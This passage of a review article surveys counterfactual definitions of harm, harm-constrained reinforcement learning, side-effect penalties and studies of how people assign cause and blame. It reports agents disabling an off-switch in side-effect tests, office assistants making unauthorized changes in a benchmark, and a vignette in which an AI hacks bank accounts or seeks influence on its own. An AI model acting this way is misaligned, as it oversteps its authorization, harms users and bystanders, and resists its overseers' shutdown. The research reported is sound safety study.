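| 5 | 5.11, harm 8.1% | 5.09, harm 10.9% | 5.25, harm 11.3% |
| 7 | 5.10, harm 6.5% | 4.90, harm 6.5% | 5.07, harm 7.7% |

Li and colleagues say that harm falls by approximately 70% when β is above 3, with a comparable outcome. In their table, harm falls by 58% to 76%, and the outcome falls by 13% to 19%.

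The pattern is reassuringly similar for all three values of ρ, but the harm rates are estimates from the same formula, not counts of harmed patients. The paper also reports identical harm rates for the unpenalized agent at every value of ρ, although the formula would normally give different ones, so some of the comparisons may mix different assumptions. None of the tests used a negative ρ, which would describe patients with a trait that makes them do well on one drug and badly on another.

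### Acting on a range

A designer who will not assume a correlation can still use the bounds. In the drug example, under the harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues, the drug scores 0.8 − λh, where h is the share of patients harmed, and no treatment scores 0.5. Since h is at most 0.2, the drug scores higher whenever λ is below 1.5, whatever the exact value of h.

When λ is above 1.5, the choice depends on how the designer handles uncertainty. An agent that assumes the worst case withholds the drug. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* describes another rule, which minimizes regret, the most that an option's score could fall short of the best option's. Withholding the drug could fall short by 0.3, if the drug harms nobody. Giving it could fall short by 0.2λ − 0.3, if it harms 20%. An agent following this rule therefore gives the drug until λ reaches 3. The paper notes that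 minimizing regret departs from classical decision theory, which maximizes expected utility.

### Whether unknowable quantities should affect decisions

Dawid and Senn, who would choose treatments by recovery rates alone, also object to counterfactuals on philosophical grounds. They argue that the pair of outcomes one patient would have with and without treatment may not be meaningful unless the world is fully deterministic, and that it is pointless to imagine what we could do with information we lack.

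Their main target is an example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. In a trial, 49% of patients recover on a drug and 21% recover without it, for men and women alike. The trial alone implies that the drug harms between 0 and 21% of patients. Mueller and Pearl then add records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Of every 100 men, 70 took it and 49 of them recovered, while 30 declined it and 21 of them recovered.

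According to the trial, 49 of 100 men would recover if all of them took the drug. The men who want the drug account for all 49, so those who would decline it never recover on it. If none took it, 21 would recover. The men who would decline it account for all 21, so those who want it never recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and harms exactly 21. The same reasoning applied to the women's records shows that the drug harms no women, although men and women had identical trial results.

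Dawid and Senn accept the arithmetic but object to how it is used. Suppose a doctor does not know whether a male patient would have chosen the drug, and insists on at least three patients saved for each one harmed. The drug saves 49% of such men and harms 21%, which is fewer than three saved for each one harmed, so the doctor would withhold it from all of them. Only 21% would then recover, compared with 49% if they all took the drug. If the doctor instead asked each man and gave him the option he preferred, 70% would recover and the drug would harm nobody.

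The calculation also assumes that the people in the trial and the people in the records are alike, including in what they would choose. Dawid and Senn consider this highly implausible. They cite an arthritis trial whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the parts even for patients who took the same drug.

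In reply to a similar critique by Sarvet and Stensrud, Mueller and Pearl argued that a counterfactual approach is vital for good decisions. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which are indispensable even for analyzing real quantities. In their example, the drug's average effect on men is positive, so an analyst who looked only at this average would miss the harm.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the comparison was uneven, because only the counterfactual analysis used the records of what men chose. An analyst who also used these records to compare averages would find that the drug lowers recovery from 70% to 0% among men who would decline it. They prove more generally that whenever the combined data show that a treatment must harm someone, the data also show that it does worse on average among either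 the people who would choose it or those who would not.

This result answers the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect harm, but it does not supply the number that a harm-penalized agent needs. In the example of 50% and 80% survival, neither kind of analysis detects any harm from the trial alone, yet the drug might be killing one in five patients, all of whom would have lived without it. Someone who believes that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one has a reason to care about that possibility. Dawid and Senn show that acting on this concern can lead to fewer recoveries, but judging decisions by the number of recoveries already assumes that the two kinds of death count equally.

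### What an agent expects to cause

An agent might learn a causal model during training, and that model would imply some amount of expected harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind show why an auditor can infer only a range for this amount from the agent's choices. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility under its model, and that the model correctly predicts the results of each action in the environment where the auditor observed the agent.

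Suppose a medical agent with utility 1 for survival and 0 for death gives everyone the drug that raises survival from 50% to 80%. Its model must include these two rates, but all three columns of the first table include them. The model could therefore predict that the drug harms nobody or that it harms one patient in five, and the agent would choose the drug in either case.

The paper's bounds do not match its definition of harm. For this example they give a range of 30% to 50%, which is the range for the share of patients who would survive either way. Under the paper's definition, the expected harm cannot exceed the 20% who die on the drug, so the correct range is again 0 to 20%. The correction does not affect the paper's conclusion.

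If the agent's model is only approximately accurate, the auditor has to allow for a wider range of possibilities. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the model's causal structure can help an observer infer more precisely what an agent will choose in new settings. They argue that safety may depend on designing or examining such models rather than relying on behavior alone.

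## Harm constraints on agents that act over many steps

When a doctor prescribes a drug, we can judge harm by comparing that one decision with a single default action. A driver makes decisions continually, and a crash may result from a choice made several seconds earlier. We therefore have to compare the driver's conduct with a default policy, which also determines what would have happened at every later step. An agent that acts over many steps may also reach a situation where some harm is unavoidable.

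### When a crash is already unavoidable

Suppose a truck moving at 10 metres per second is 6 metres from a wall that it cannot steer around. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The truck hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it, and full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 6.3 metres per second.

If some training runs start in a state where a collision is unavoidable, no policy can bring the collision rate to zero. Under a ban on collisions, a Lagrange multiplier that grows whenever the agent exceeds the limit will then grow forever. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) warn in *Do No Harm* that this destabilizes learning. Designers commonly avoid the problem by starting every run in a safe state, such as a standstill. The agent then gets little practice near the limits of its brakes and may drive badly when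 it reaches them. Ice or another driver can also make a collision unavoidable, wherever the run starts.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can still stay safe. The truck is outside it at 6 metres from the wall but would be inside it at 12. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that, by definition, every state outside the kernel leads to failure in finite time. No policy can guarantee safety forever against random disturbances of unlimited size, so *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker version that requires only a high probability of safety over a fixed number of steps.

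Vaskov and colleagues count a state as viable if, for every possible course of chance events, some sequence of actions avoids a violation. The sequence may vary with the course of events, so a state can count as viable even if an agent starting there would have to know the future to stay safe. They also define a kernel for a particular policy, the set of states from which that policy always stays safe. This second kernel is easier to compute, and they use it in their experiments.

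### Three ways to be no worse than the default

Vaskov and colleagues assume that the designer can supply a default policy μ, such as maximum braking, that avoids violations where possible and otherwise limits their severity. They follow Richens and colleagues in comparing the agent with a default action rather than a default utility, which the designer would have to work out from the vehicle's dynamics.

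Let g(s) measure how badly state s violates the safety requirement, with zero or less meaning safe. For a vehicle, g might be how far it has gone into an obstacle. Let G be the largest discounted value of g in the rest of a run, and write [x]₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The three constraints on the learned policy π are:

1. On average over all starting states and chance events, E[G under π] ≤ E[G under μ]₊, with negative values set to zero before averaging.
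2. At each state the agent visits, E[G under π] − [E[G under μ]]₊ ≤ 0.
3. At each state the agent visits, E[G under π − [G under μ with the same chance events]₊]₊ = 0.

The two constraints can give different results. For example, of 100 runs, 50 start on a straight road and 50 on a bend, and braking leads to 10 crashes in each group. A policy that never crashes on the straight but crashes 20 times on the bend satisfies the first constraint, because braking also leads to 20 crashes in total. It fails the second because braking leads to only 10 crashes from the bend.

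Now suppose that braking fails on runs with ice and swerving fails on runs with a strong gust. Ice and gusts each occur on 10 runs in each half, never on the same run. From either start, always swerving crashes as often as braking, so it satisfies the second constraint too. But it fails the third, because it crashes on the 20 runs with gusts, where braking would have been safe. The difference between the second and third constraints is like the difference between a drug's average effect and the number of patients it harms.

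Setting the default's negative values to zero keeps the constraints from being too strict. If braking would stop a truck 2 metres short of an obstacle and the agent stops it half a metre short, the agent has violated nothing, so no harm is recorded.

The third constraint allows no harm, whatever the benefit. A policy that prevented all 20 of the default's crashes but caused a new one would violate it. Under the harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues, that policy would score higher than the default unless λ was very large.

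All three constraints also compare only the size of violations. If a truck is certain to hit something, the third constraint permits it to swerve into a pedestrian instead of a wall, as long as g is no higher for the pedestrian than for the wall. A designer who wants to rule this out has to define g so that hitting a pedestrian gets the higher value.

### Replaying the same chance events

To estimate harm, a training program has to find out what the default policy would have done on the same run. Vaskov and colleagues assume access to a simulator that records every random disturbance. One round of training works as follows:

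1. The agent drives for 24 steps under its current policy while the program stores the states and disturbances.
2. From each state it visited, the program restarts the simulator and applies the default policy for a few steps, using the recorded disturbances. It used five steps in one experiment and four in the other.
3. A neural network estimates how bad the default's violations would be after that.
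4. The program compares the two outcomes, calculates the harm and adjusts the policy to increase reward and reduce harm. The weight on harm is a Lagrange multiplier.

If the truck went 0.4 metres into an obstacle but only 0.1 metres into it in the replay, the harm is 0.3. If the truck stopped short of the obstacle in the replay, the harm is 0.4.

Steps 2 and 3 use a formula that works backwards from the end of the replay:

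estimate(s) = max{g(s), γ[κ × estimate(s′) + (1 − κ) × V(s′)]}

Here s′ is the next state in the replay, V is the network's prediction and κ is a number from 0 to 1. A higher κ gives more weight to this run's disturbances and less to what usually happens. The network predicts an average over chance events, so the method only approximates the third constraint. If the ice that matters lies beyond the replayed steps, the comparison is closer to the second constraint.

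Each replay starts from the agent's current state, which could create a gap like the one Herlau closed with a running maximum. Once a truck is going too fast to stop, braking would no longer prevent the crash, so continuing to speed appears to do less harm. Vaskov and colleagues therefore constrain the largest harm found at any point in the run. A replay that starts before the truck sped up will show that braking would have kept it safe.

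### The rover and the truck

The first experiment simulated a rover driving through a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip. The default was to brake fully while steering toward the centre, and half the runs started where this would not prevent a violation. The second simulated a tractor parking its trailer. The default was to brake fully without turning the wheel, which failed from 22% of starts. The severity of a collision rose with the square of the speed.

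Vaskov and colleagues tested each policy on 20,000 starts. In the table, "harm" is the share of agents that did worse than the default would have, and "success" is the share that reached the goal safely from starts where the default was safe. One version of each constraint limits the amount of violation or harm, and the other limits its probability.

| Constraint | Version | Rover harm | Rover success | Parking harm | Parking success |
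|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe starts only | amount | 10% | 92% | 18% | 90% |
| Ordinary, safe starts only | probability | 5% | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| No worse on average | amount | 6% | 96% | 23% | 79% |
| No worse on average | probability | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| No worse at each state | amount | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| No worse at each state | probability | 3% | 89% | 18% | 92% |
| No harm on the same run | amount | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
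| No harm on the same run | probability | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

Two earlier methods by other researchers had harm rates of 6% and 9% with the rover and 18% and 20% in parking. The extra replays and networks lengthened training by 5% for the rover and 25% for the truck.

A different harm constraint performed best in each experiment. Limiting the probability of harm worked best for the rover but did slightly worse than an ordinary constraint in parking. Vaskov and colleagues explain that avoiding all harm in parking required braking at exactly the maximum, which a policy that chooses its actions partly at random rarely does. Limiting the amount of harm worked best in parking but did worse than a simpler method with the rover. A designer with a new task would not know in advance which version to use.

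With 20,000 tests, the gap between 2% and 4% is too large to be explained by chance in which starting points were tested. Chance in training could still explain it, because the tables give one figure per method and no spread across repeated training runs. All methods used the same training parameters, so another method might have done better with parameters tuned for it. When a policy got worse near the end of training, Vaskov and colleagues used an earlier version with fewer violations.

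In the parking task, the constraint seems to have helped mainly from starts where a crash was likely. From starts where braking was safe, the best harm-constrained policy and the best ordinary one both stayed safe 94% of the time. If the harm rates compare each agent with braking from its starting position, most of the gap between 11% and 16% must come from the other starts, where the ordinary policy, which had trained only from a standstill, made crashes worse. The harm-constrained policy also had the fewest and least severe violations overall, and this result does not depend on the default.

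When the default is weak, an agent can cause avoidable damage without it counting as harm. If the agent could swerve around an obstacle but the default would hit it, hitting it just as hard counts as no harm. In parking, the learned policies stayed safe from some starting points where the default, braking without steering, failed. Vaskov and colleagues designed both defaults by hand and suggest learning them in future work.

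As with any simulated replay, the harm rates hold only for the simulator that produced them. The trained policy drives without the simulator, but it has learned to avoid what counted as harm there.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates harm from records. It also allows a default policy and compares the agent's action with it at each step, but it considers only that step's outcome when measuring harm. If a drug helps this month but makes every treatment less effective next month, the later loss lowers the agent's expected return but is not counted in the harm rate for prescribing the drug.

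### Using the best available action as the standard

A designer could replace the hand-made default with the least harmful thing the agent can do. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train robots to maximize reward where safety is possible and to minimize the worst violation where it isn't. A network learns Q(s, a), the worst violation that would follow action a even if the robot did its best afterwards. A second network, the filter, changes each action proposed by the task policy from a to a′ so as to minimize

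‖a′ − a‖² + λ[Q(s, a′) + δ]₊,

where δ is a safety margin. If a safe action exists and λ is large, the filter makes the smallest change that reaches one. If none exists, the second term is positive for every action, so the same formula selects an action close to the least harmful one. The task policy trains with the filter in place and receives only the task reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep out of an area representing a person. While walking, it stayed out in 99.95% of trials and earned 97% as much reward as it did without a filter. When something pushed the robot, it stayed out in 85.5% of trials, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best competing method. The difference between the two methods is small enough to be chance. The robot learned to fall away from the person when it could not keep its balance, and as a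 result it earned about a third less reward than it did with the competing methods.

This standard is stricter than a default policy because it covers every violation the robot could have avoided, including those that braking would not have prevented. It depends on how well the first network has learned which violations are avoidable, and Zhang and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained system. They measured harm by how far the robot entered the area, not by how badly it would have injured anyone.

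### Side effects and the vase on the conveyor belt

Researchers met the problem of choosing a default for a sequence of actions several years earlier, in work on side effects. A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention vases in the reward. The proposed remedy was a general penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

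The measure d is how different two states are, and the baseline is the state to which the current state is compared. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a poor choice of either gives the agent bad incentives.

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase it can never get back, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Relative reachability instead averages, over all states, how much harder each one has become to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalized this idea as attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them:

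penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return on goal i that the agent could still obtain after taking action a in state s. The goals need not involve vases. In one test, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it could not be recovered.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. An agent with no penalty usually leaves the sushi alone.

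A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In that state the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The penalty again caused the bad behavior, since an agent without one almost always kept the vase safe.

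Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase to safety. Putting the vase back is then compared with leaving it safe, so the agent has nothing to gain by undoing the rescue.

The same change of baseline helps with the case of the surgeon who saves a patient's life but carelessly damages a nerve. The nerve damage counts as a harm if the baseline is the surgeon stopping just before the careless cut.

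Stepwise inaction fails when effects are delayed. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it. Turner and colleagues found a similar failure with an off-switch that ends the run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Because the agent could wait one step and still disable the switch at the next, disabling it now appears to gain only one step of activity. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

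The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing for several more steps, after both the action and the alternative. With this addition, attainable utility preservation passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests. The versions with the other two baselines each failed at least one. A version that penalized only losses of ability also did, because an agent that avoids shutdown gains abilities.

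Doing nothing can be dangerous, as in Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the controls at any moment leads to a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car has no further effect, so the agent is not penalized for it. They suggest following the road as a better default but note that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. Vaskov and colleagues' method has much the same structure as stepwise inaction with simulated follow-up, except that the designer replaces "do nothing" with a policy suited to the vehicle.

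### Later baselines

Recent work has kept these penalties but often changed the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes a form of attainable utility preservation the fourth of five ranked objectives, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the world exactly as it is. In a world that changes by itself, this baseline would bring back the sushi problem, because the agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause.

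*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so the long-run violation rate approaches a chosen target. Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks ethical violations such as stealing and deception. The games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Only violations beyond that number counted.

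In one game, an agent without the penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54. With a target rate of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% and the reward was 49. Always choosing the baseline action earned a reward of 35. A language model counted the violations during these runs. The count also excludes whatever is unavoidable at the current step, so an agent receives no extra penalty for reaching a situation where every option is bad. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that choosing a baseline can be difficult.

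*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes judging an agent's performance against the baseline of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. The work on side effects instead uses baselines to limit an agent's impact.

For office assistants built on language models, doing nothing is a poor baseline because the user has asked for something to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists the changes that each request authorizes and counts any other change as a side effect. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email, for example, the assistant may not also comment on a linked internal ticket. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized change. The rate was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (5.5%) and highest for Qwen 3.5 Plus (25.9%). Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the assistant should have asked what the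 user meant. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also made an unauthorized change.

Training may not easily fix the ambiguous cases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which traces its concern to the work on side effects, trained models on examples of what not to do. None of the models learned to ask when a new task involved an ambiguous contact.

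Checking an agent's changes against a list of authorized ones requires no causal model or simulator. But the check ignores consequences, so it counts a harmless extra comment as a violation and allows a damaging reply if the user requested it. Someone also has to write the list for each task, just as someone had to choose braking as a truck's default.

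## How people judge cause, blame and harm

Researchers usually test a definition of cause or harm against their own intuitions about a few invented cases. Psychologists ask groups of people to judge similar cases. Their experiments support the idea that people judge causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But people also rate some causes above others for reasons that a basic causal model leaves out, such as whether someone broke a rule or was following orders.

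### Billiard balls

In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (2021), Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues showed people short videos of colliding billiard balls. In the simplest videos, ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. Viewers rated how much A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from going through.

The counterfactual simulation model assumes that people judge whether ball A caused ball B to go through the gate by imagining the scene without A. Since nobody can predict a ball's path exactly, the model replays the scene 1,000 times without A, adding small random errors to B's direction. If B went through the gate in the video but misses it in 900 of the replays, the probability that A made the difference is 0.9.

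In a preliminary study with 18 videos, 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A had been absent, and another 41 rated A's causal role. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.

The collisions also differed between those videos, so people might have been responding to what they saw rather than what they imagined. Experiment 1 ruled this out with pairs of videos in which the balls moved identically. In one video of each pair, a brick stood in B's original path to the gate, and in the other it stood out of the way. The 82 participants gave A a high rating when the brick would have blocked B, and a low one when B would have gone through anyway. A theory that considers only the actual collision cannot explain this difference. The correlation between counterfactual and causal answers was 0.95.

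The model also predicted people's counterfactual answers better with the random errors (a correlation of 0.96) than when it replayed the physics exactly (0.86).

With two possible causes, the model needs more than the but-for test. It first asks whether removing a ball would have changed the outcome in any detail, including when and where the target ball crossed the line. A ball that passes this test is then rated on four further questions:

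- Whether: would removing the ball have changed whether the target went through the gate?
- How: would nudging the ball's starting position have changed when or where the target went through?
- Sufficient: would the ball have made the difference if the other ball had been absent?
- Robust: would it still have made the difference if the other ball had started from a slightly different place?

The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the four answers, with weights estimated from people's ratings. The table gives the model's answers for three cases like those in the philosophical literature.

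| Case | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | either | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Either ball enough | either | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| One ball arrives first | first | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| One ball arrives first | second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ball that arrives too late gets no credit, just as the Halpern–Pearl definition does not count the cannonball that hit Batman's body as a cause. When either ball alone would have been enough, each gets partial credit, which falls between the results of the definition's older and modified versions.

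In the experiment with two possible causes, people's ratings depended on the answers to more than one of these questions, and the model fitted the ratings better than a rival model that used only features of the actual collisions. Gerstenberg and colleagues could not test robustness separately, because in their videos it almost always went together with the "whether" answer.

*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) extends the approach to how people assign responsibility to one another. But the billiard-ball experiments involved no duties, and the experimenters told viewers which balls to rate. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not explain why people cite a struck match as the cause of a fire and ignore the oxygen.

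### Broken rules

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people choose among causes partly by asking which one was abnormal. In one experiment they report, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both acts were but-for causes of the problem, since one more pen would have been enough. Yet on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people's agreement averaged 5.2 that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did.

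Perhaps people were only saying whom they blamed. The psychologist Mark Alicke and the philosopher Julia Driver have each proposed explanations of this kind. To test these explanations, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which someone or something broke a norm but nobody deserved blame for the outcome.

In the first story, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The pharmacist confirms that the drug is in stock. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids this use of the drug, and the patient recovers. People rated the claim that the doctor's decision caused the recovery at 3.9 and the same claim about the pharmacist's decision at 2.5. In the second story, a machine short-circuits because a red wire and a black wire touch a battery at the same time, when only the black wire was supposed to. People rated the claim that the red wire caused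 the short circuit at 4.9 and the same claim about the black wire at 2.7. Philosophers also gave higher ratings to the doctor's decision and the red wire.

The drug story is the weaker evidence. A score of 3.9 is just below the middle of the scale, so on average people did not agree that the doctor caused the recovery. The doctor's job, deciding whether the drug suited the patient, also seems more relevant to a recovery than checking the stock. The wire result is harder to explain by blame, because people do not blame wires.

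Hitchcock and Knobe think the pattern serves a purpose. A causal model lists every change that could have prevented an outcome, and when people name "the" cause, they pick out the change that should be made. Stopping professors from taking pens is a better remedy than leaving the assistants without any. In another of their examples, a machine breaks down because Lauren forgot to oil it. Jane could have oiled it too, but giving her the job might disrupt the work she is supposed to do. People agreed that Lauren caused the breakdown and disagreed that Jane did.

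Halpern and Hitchcock added a ranking of situations by normality to the formal definition, and this ranking can reproduce these verdicts. It is less clear that a designer should always want it to, because later experiments found that breaking a norm raises causal ratings even when the norm has nothing to do with the outcome. In those cases, enforcing the norm would not have prevented the outcome.

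### Harm by doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by a failure to act. A well-known 1991 experiment asked people to compare the two kinds of harm. Critics suspected that the effect depended on this comparison, so Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment with 313 people who each saw only one version of a story (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020).

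In one story, a tennis player named John is about to face a stronger opponent who is allergic to cayenne pepper. At dinner the night before, John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while his opponent orders it. In both versions, John wants his opponent to fall ill, and his conduct is a but-for cause because the opponent would have avoided the dressing if John had behaved differently. In the second story, a witness to a car accident harms an innocent driver by lying to the police or by failing to speak up.

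People judged the harmful actions more immoral than the omissions by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and assigned more responsibility for them by 0.40 to 0.53. They also rated the actions as more causal and more intentional, by 0.21 to 0.58. Seeing less causation and intent in omissions could lead people to condemn them less, or could result from condemning them less.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average difference between action and inaction of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings, gave mixed results.

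With a difference of this size, the ratings of actions and omissions overlap widely. People's judgements therefore give little support to a rule that penalizes only actions, such as the one *RLVP* recommends for practical reasons. They also don't support treating actions and omissions exactly alike, as a but-for test alone would.

### Intention on the trolley tracks

Max Kleiman-Weiner tested a formal account of intention on people before he and Halpern published their 2018 definition. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a decision as a diagram of the agent's choices, their effects and the value of each effect to the agent. A program works out the agent's best plan, then deletes effects from the diagram and plans again. Under this account, the agent intended the smallest set of effects whose deletion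 changes the plan.

An observer does not know what the agent values. The model therefore starts with a low probability that the agent wants anyone dead and revises it after seeing what the agent does. It then predicts how permissible people will find the action:

permissibility = 0.8 × f(probability of intended harm) + 0.2 × g(lives saved − lives lost)

Both f and g are S-shaped curves between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent diverts a trolley, saving five people and killing one. If the probability that the agent intended harm rises from 10% to 90%, permissibility falls from about 0.80 to 0.17. If that probability stays at 10% but the agent saves one person and kills five, permissibility falls only to 0.69. In the model, the number of deaths matters mostly as evidence of intention, since someone who kills five people to save one may well have wanted them dead.

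In the experiment, 100 people judged 11 versions of the side-track case, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on each track. The agent threw the switch every time. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers. People found it highly impermissible to kill two strangers to save one, but permissible to kill two strangers to save a brother. The model accounts for this difference by inferring that the agent was loyal to the brother and did not mean to kill the strangers.

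The high correlation is limited evidence about how people judge means and side effects, because all 11 versions used the ordinary side track, where the deaths are never a means of saving anyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on earlier experiments for the loop track. The model also has five adjustable parameters, although a version with three did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.95.

In another of their examples, a trolley is heading for one person. The agent can throw one switch to divert it toward five people, then a second to send it onto an empty track. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to approve of throwing the first switch if the agent means to throw the second. A filter that checks one action at a time would block the first switch and let the one person die.

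### An AI that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a case in which a user named Henry asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars.

Fifty people rated the AI and Henry on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI a larger causal role (80 to 42) and more blame (78 to 45), and thought it better able to foresee the outcome (68 to 38). They rated the losses as less likely without the AI (16) than without Henry (38), so they considered the AI more necessary. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

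The second study varied who made the decisions, with a little over 50 people for each version. When Henry ordered the AI to hack the bank, the causal ratings reversed to 62 for the AI and 82 for Henry, and the blame ratings were 47 and 87. Yet people thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without Henry. In a third version, Henry only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI decided to seek wealth and influence for itself. The ratings were almost the same as when Henry asked it to make money. Henry's causal rating was still 48, although he had not requested the theft in any form.

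A third study, with about 80 people per version, swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. The table combines the causal ratings from the second and third studies.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Rating of instructor | Who hacked | Rating of hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Henry | 82 | AI | 62 |
| Hack the bank | AI | 56 | Henry | 84 |
| Make money | Henry | 51 | AI | 80 |
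| Make money | AI | 27 | Henry | 93 |

In all four comparisons, people rated Henry higher than the AI in the same role. When the instruction was to hack the bank, people considered him the greater cause whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as a tool, while a human who receives the same order could refuse.

### The developer and the parts of the machine

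The fourth study added the AI's developer, again with about 80 people per version. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Henry only asked for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Henry went shopping while it worked.

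| Measure | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role, hack ordered | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Likelihood of losses without them, hack ordered | 59 | 24 | 29 |
| Causal role, money requested | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Likelihood of losses without them, money requested | 57 | 19 | 28 |

When Henry ordered the hack, people rated him the greatest cause of the losses, even though they thought the losses would probably have happened without him. They may have assumed that another criminal would have given the same order. This is the reverse of the billiard-ball results, where the ball that made the most difference got the highest rating.

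When Henry only asked for money, participants gave the developer about as high a causal rating as the AI, and more blame (82 to 68). Carro and Lagnado point out that their participants readily held the developer responsible, although some scholars fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for what an autonomous system does.

The paper also concludes that mentioning the developer lowers the ratings of the user but not of the AI. The evidence for this is thin. When Henry ordered the hack, his causal rating did not fall. When he asked for money, it fell from 51 in the second study to 38, but the second study's story had mentioned his political campaign. In the first study, which mentioned neither the campaign nor the developer, his rating was only 42.

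The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Henry ordered the hack, he got 89, the language model 52 and the tool 57. When he only asked for money, he got 25, the language model 69 and the tool 78. The missing campaign again makes the comparison with the second study uneven, but Henry's 25 is also well below his 42 in the first study, where he did the same thing. People seem to excuse a user when they hear more about the components between the user and the harm.

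All five studies used one story and online participants from Britain and the United States. Carro and Lagnado report that evidence from other settings is mixed. People blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, but blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision about farming.

### Where the definitions and the ratings part

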